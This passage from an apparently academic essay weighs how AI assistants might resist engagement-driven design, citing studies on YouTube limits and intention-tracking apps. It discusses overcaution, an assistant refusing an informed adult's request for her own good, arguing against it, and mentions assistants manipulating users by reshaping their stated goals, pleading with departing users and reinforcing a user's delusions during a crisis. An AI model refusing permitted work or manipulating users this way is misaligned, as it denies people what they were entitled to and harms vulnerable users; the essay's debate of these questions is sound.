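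Following up with users is intrusive, and their answers are noisy. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-up should be voluntary and minimal, and that the usual alternatives, engagement and retention, also shape users' lives without anyone checking the results. This is a reasonable answer to the privacy objection, but it does not address Bernheim's objection. He doubts that anyone can measure wellbeing directly and sees serious conceptual difficulties in trying. Kanwal and Tran's work also points to the risk that a model that learns to minimise reported regret could succeed by persuading the student that she never cared much about writing.

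Letting users opt in answers most of the charge of paternalism, although Anderson and colleagues admit that labels and defaults still steer people. But only the sophisticated student will choose the coach, because the naive one expects to manage without it. Making the coach the default would reach the naive student too, but it would bring back much of the paternalism.

### Limits that users set themselves

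Self-imposed limits have the same gap, but they answer more of the objections than the other options do, because the user chooses both the goal and the limit. *SwitchTube* tested an unusually gentle kind of limit. For three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change how they used YouTube watched its videos through a research app. The Explore version opened with recommendations and played the next video automatically. Focus opened with a search box and hid recommendations. Switch let people move between the two at any time. The ratings are medians on seven-point scales.

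| Version | Felt in control | Satisfied | Fitted personal goals | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 117 |
| Focus | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 145 |
| Switch | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 107 |

People spent more time in Focus than in Explore and still rated Focus higher, so a design can serve users' goals better without reducing their use. They often started in Focus to find a particular video, then switched to Explore for related ones. Some valued being able to switch even when they did not do so.

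The comparison makes the version with the switch look somewhat better than it is. Everyone used that version last, when they knew both modes well, and its lead over Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction. Explore was also a poor imitation of YouTube. It added the word "viral" to people's searches and could not personalise recommendations, which would have made them more satisfying and more tempting.

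An assistant could offer the same arrangement by starting with hints and switching to finished answers on request. That would probably suit someone who forgets what she meant to do. It would help the chess players less, because their help button was also available at any time.

The intention-tracking assistant enforces a stated goal more actively. Choi and colleagues compared it with a simpler app that displayed the person's intention and repeated it every 25 minutes. People were off task 10 per cent of the time with the assistant and 17 per cent with the simpler app. These estimates are weak evidence on their own because they came from the same language model that sent the alerts. However, people's own ratings also favoured the assistant, at 4.44 out of five compared with 4.23. The assistant also interrupted their work more, and of the 161 notifications they rated, they marked 50 as wrong.

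It does not rank users' goals by worth. If someone states that she wants to rest and watch YouTube, it treats her work messages as the distraction, even if a designer thinks she ought to be working. This almost completely answers the objection about values.

### From hooking users to refusing them

The objections apply much more strongly to some ways of resisting engagement than to others. A developer who decides not to train an assistant to write cliffhangers or plead with users who say goodbye doesn't have to know which of the student's selves is the true one, since neither asked for a cliffhanger. The developer also doesn't have to estimate her β or judge how she should spend her evenings. If the decision is a mistake, it may affect millions of users, but it does little harm to each of them because anyone who wants to continue can type another message. The decision also reduces the developer's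 influence over the student, so it is unlikely to be a disguise for self-interest.

One remaining objection is that an assistant that never suggested a next step would sometimes leave people worse off. If the student's essay cites a book that does not exist, she would want the assistant to offer to check the other references. A developer can apply Lange's question about motive by asking whether it would keep such an offer if the offer made people use the assistant less.

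The other extreme is to refuse a clear, informed request. Suppose the student knows what she will lose, has set no limit, and asks for her essay. Refusing for her own good overrules tonight's choice in favour of yesterday's, which Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not support. The assistant would have to assume that her internality is larger than the value of her evening, that nothing unusual has happened today, and that the designer's view of delegation is more than a matter of taste. Each assumption may hold for a particular student, but all three would need to hold together. Refusing also fails if she opens another assistant.

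An assistant's refusal is much easier to defend when it does not rest on the developer's view of what is good for the student. She may have asked for the refusal herself by setting a limit in advance. Or her school may forbid handing in work she did not write, in which case refusing protects her classmates and the value of their marks. This second reason concerns externalities and would apply even to a student with no present bias.

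Questions and candid answers are closer to the first case than the second. They leave the choice with the user, so if the assistant guesses wrong, she loses only a moment reading. The objection about values still applies, because somebody decides which requests prompt a question. An assistant that asks "are you sure?" about essays but never about spreadsheets reflects a view about what people should do for themselves. Tying the questions to goals the user has stated removes most of this problem.

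### Minors and acute crises

The case against overruling an informed adult assumes that she can decide for herself. This assumption is weaker for children, for reasons that have little to do with β. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers' opinions, and values that are still forming are a less settled long-run standard. Denton and colleagues point to research in which adolescents who confided only in chatbots could lose some of their sense of meaning and connection. Parents and schools already have authority to set limits for children. An assistant that follows a teacher's rule about hints carries out a decision by someone entitled to make it, so the developer does not need a theory of the pupil's true preferences.

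This authority has limits. A sixteen-year-old asking about her health may have good reason not to involve her parents, and she would find a rule suited to a ten-year-old insulting. The developer also has to find out which users are children, which reduces privacy for adults as well. A rule against hooking users requires no age check, which is a reason to apply it at every age.

In an acute crisis, a person may be temporarily unable to weigh her options at all. Kanwal and Tran note that bioethicists separate autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. If someone has not slept for three days and believes that a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy to her, her wish to keep talking is not a considered preference that the assistant ought to respect. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users disclosed distress and lost sleep while the assistant carried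 on as enthusiastically as before. The possible harm is also severe and sometimes irreversible, so waiting for better evidence about what she wants can be a worse mistake than acting without it.

These grounds justify stronger action than present bias does, but only while the crisis lasts. They also call for a different response, because ending the chat or adding a delay could leave a desperate person alone. An assistant should stop reinforcing the belief, keep talking, and help her reach somebody who can be with her.
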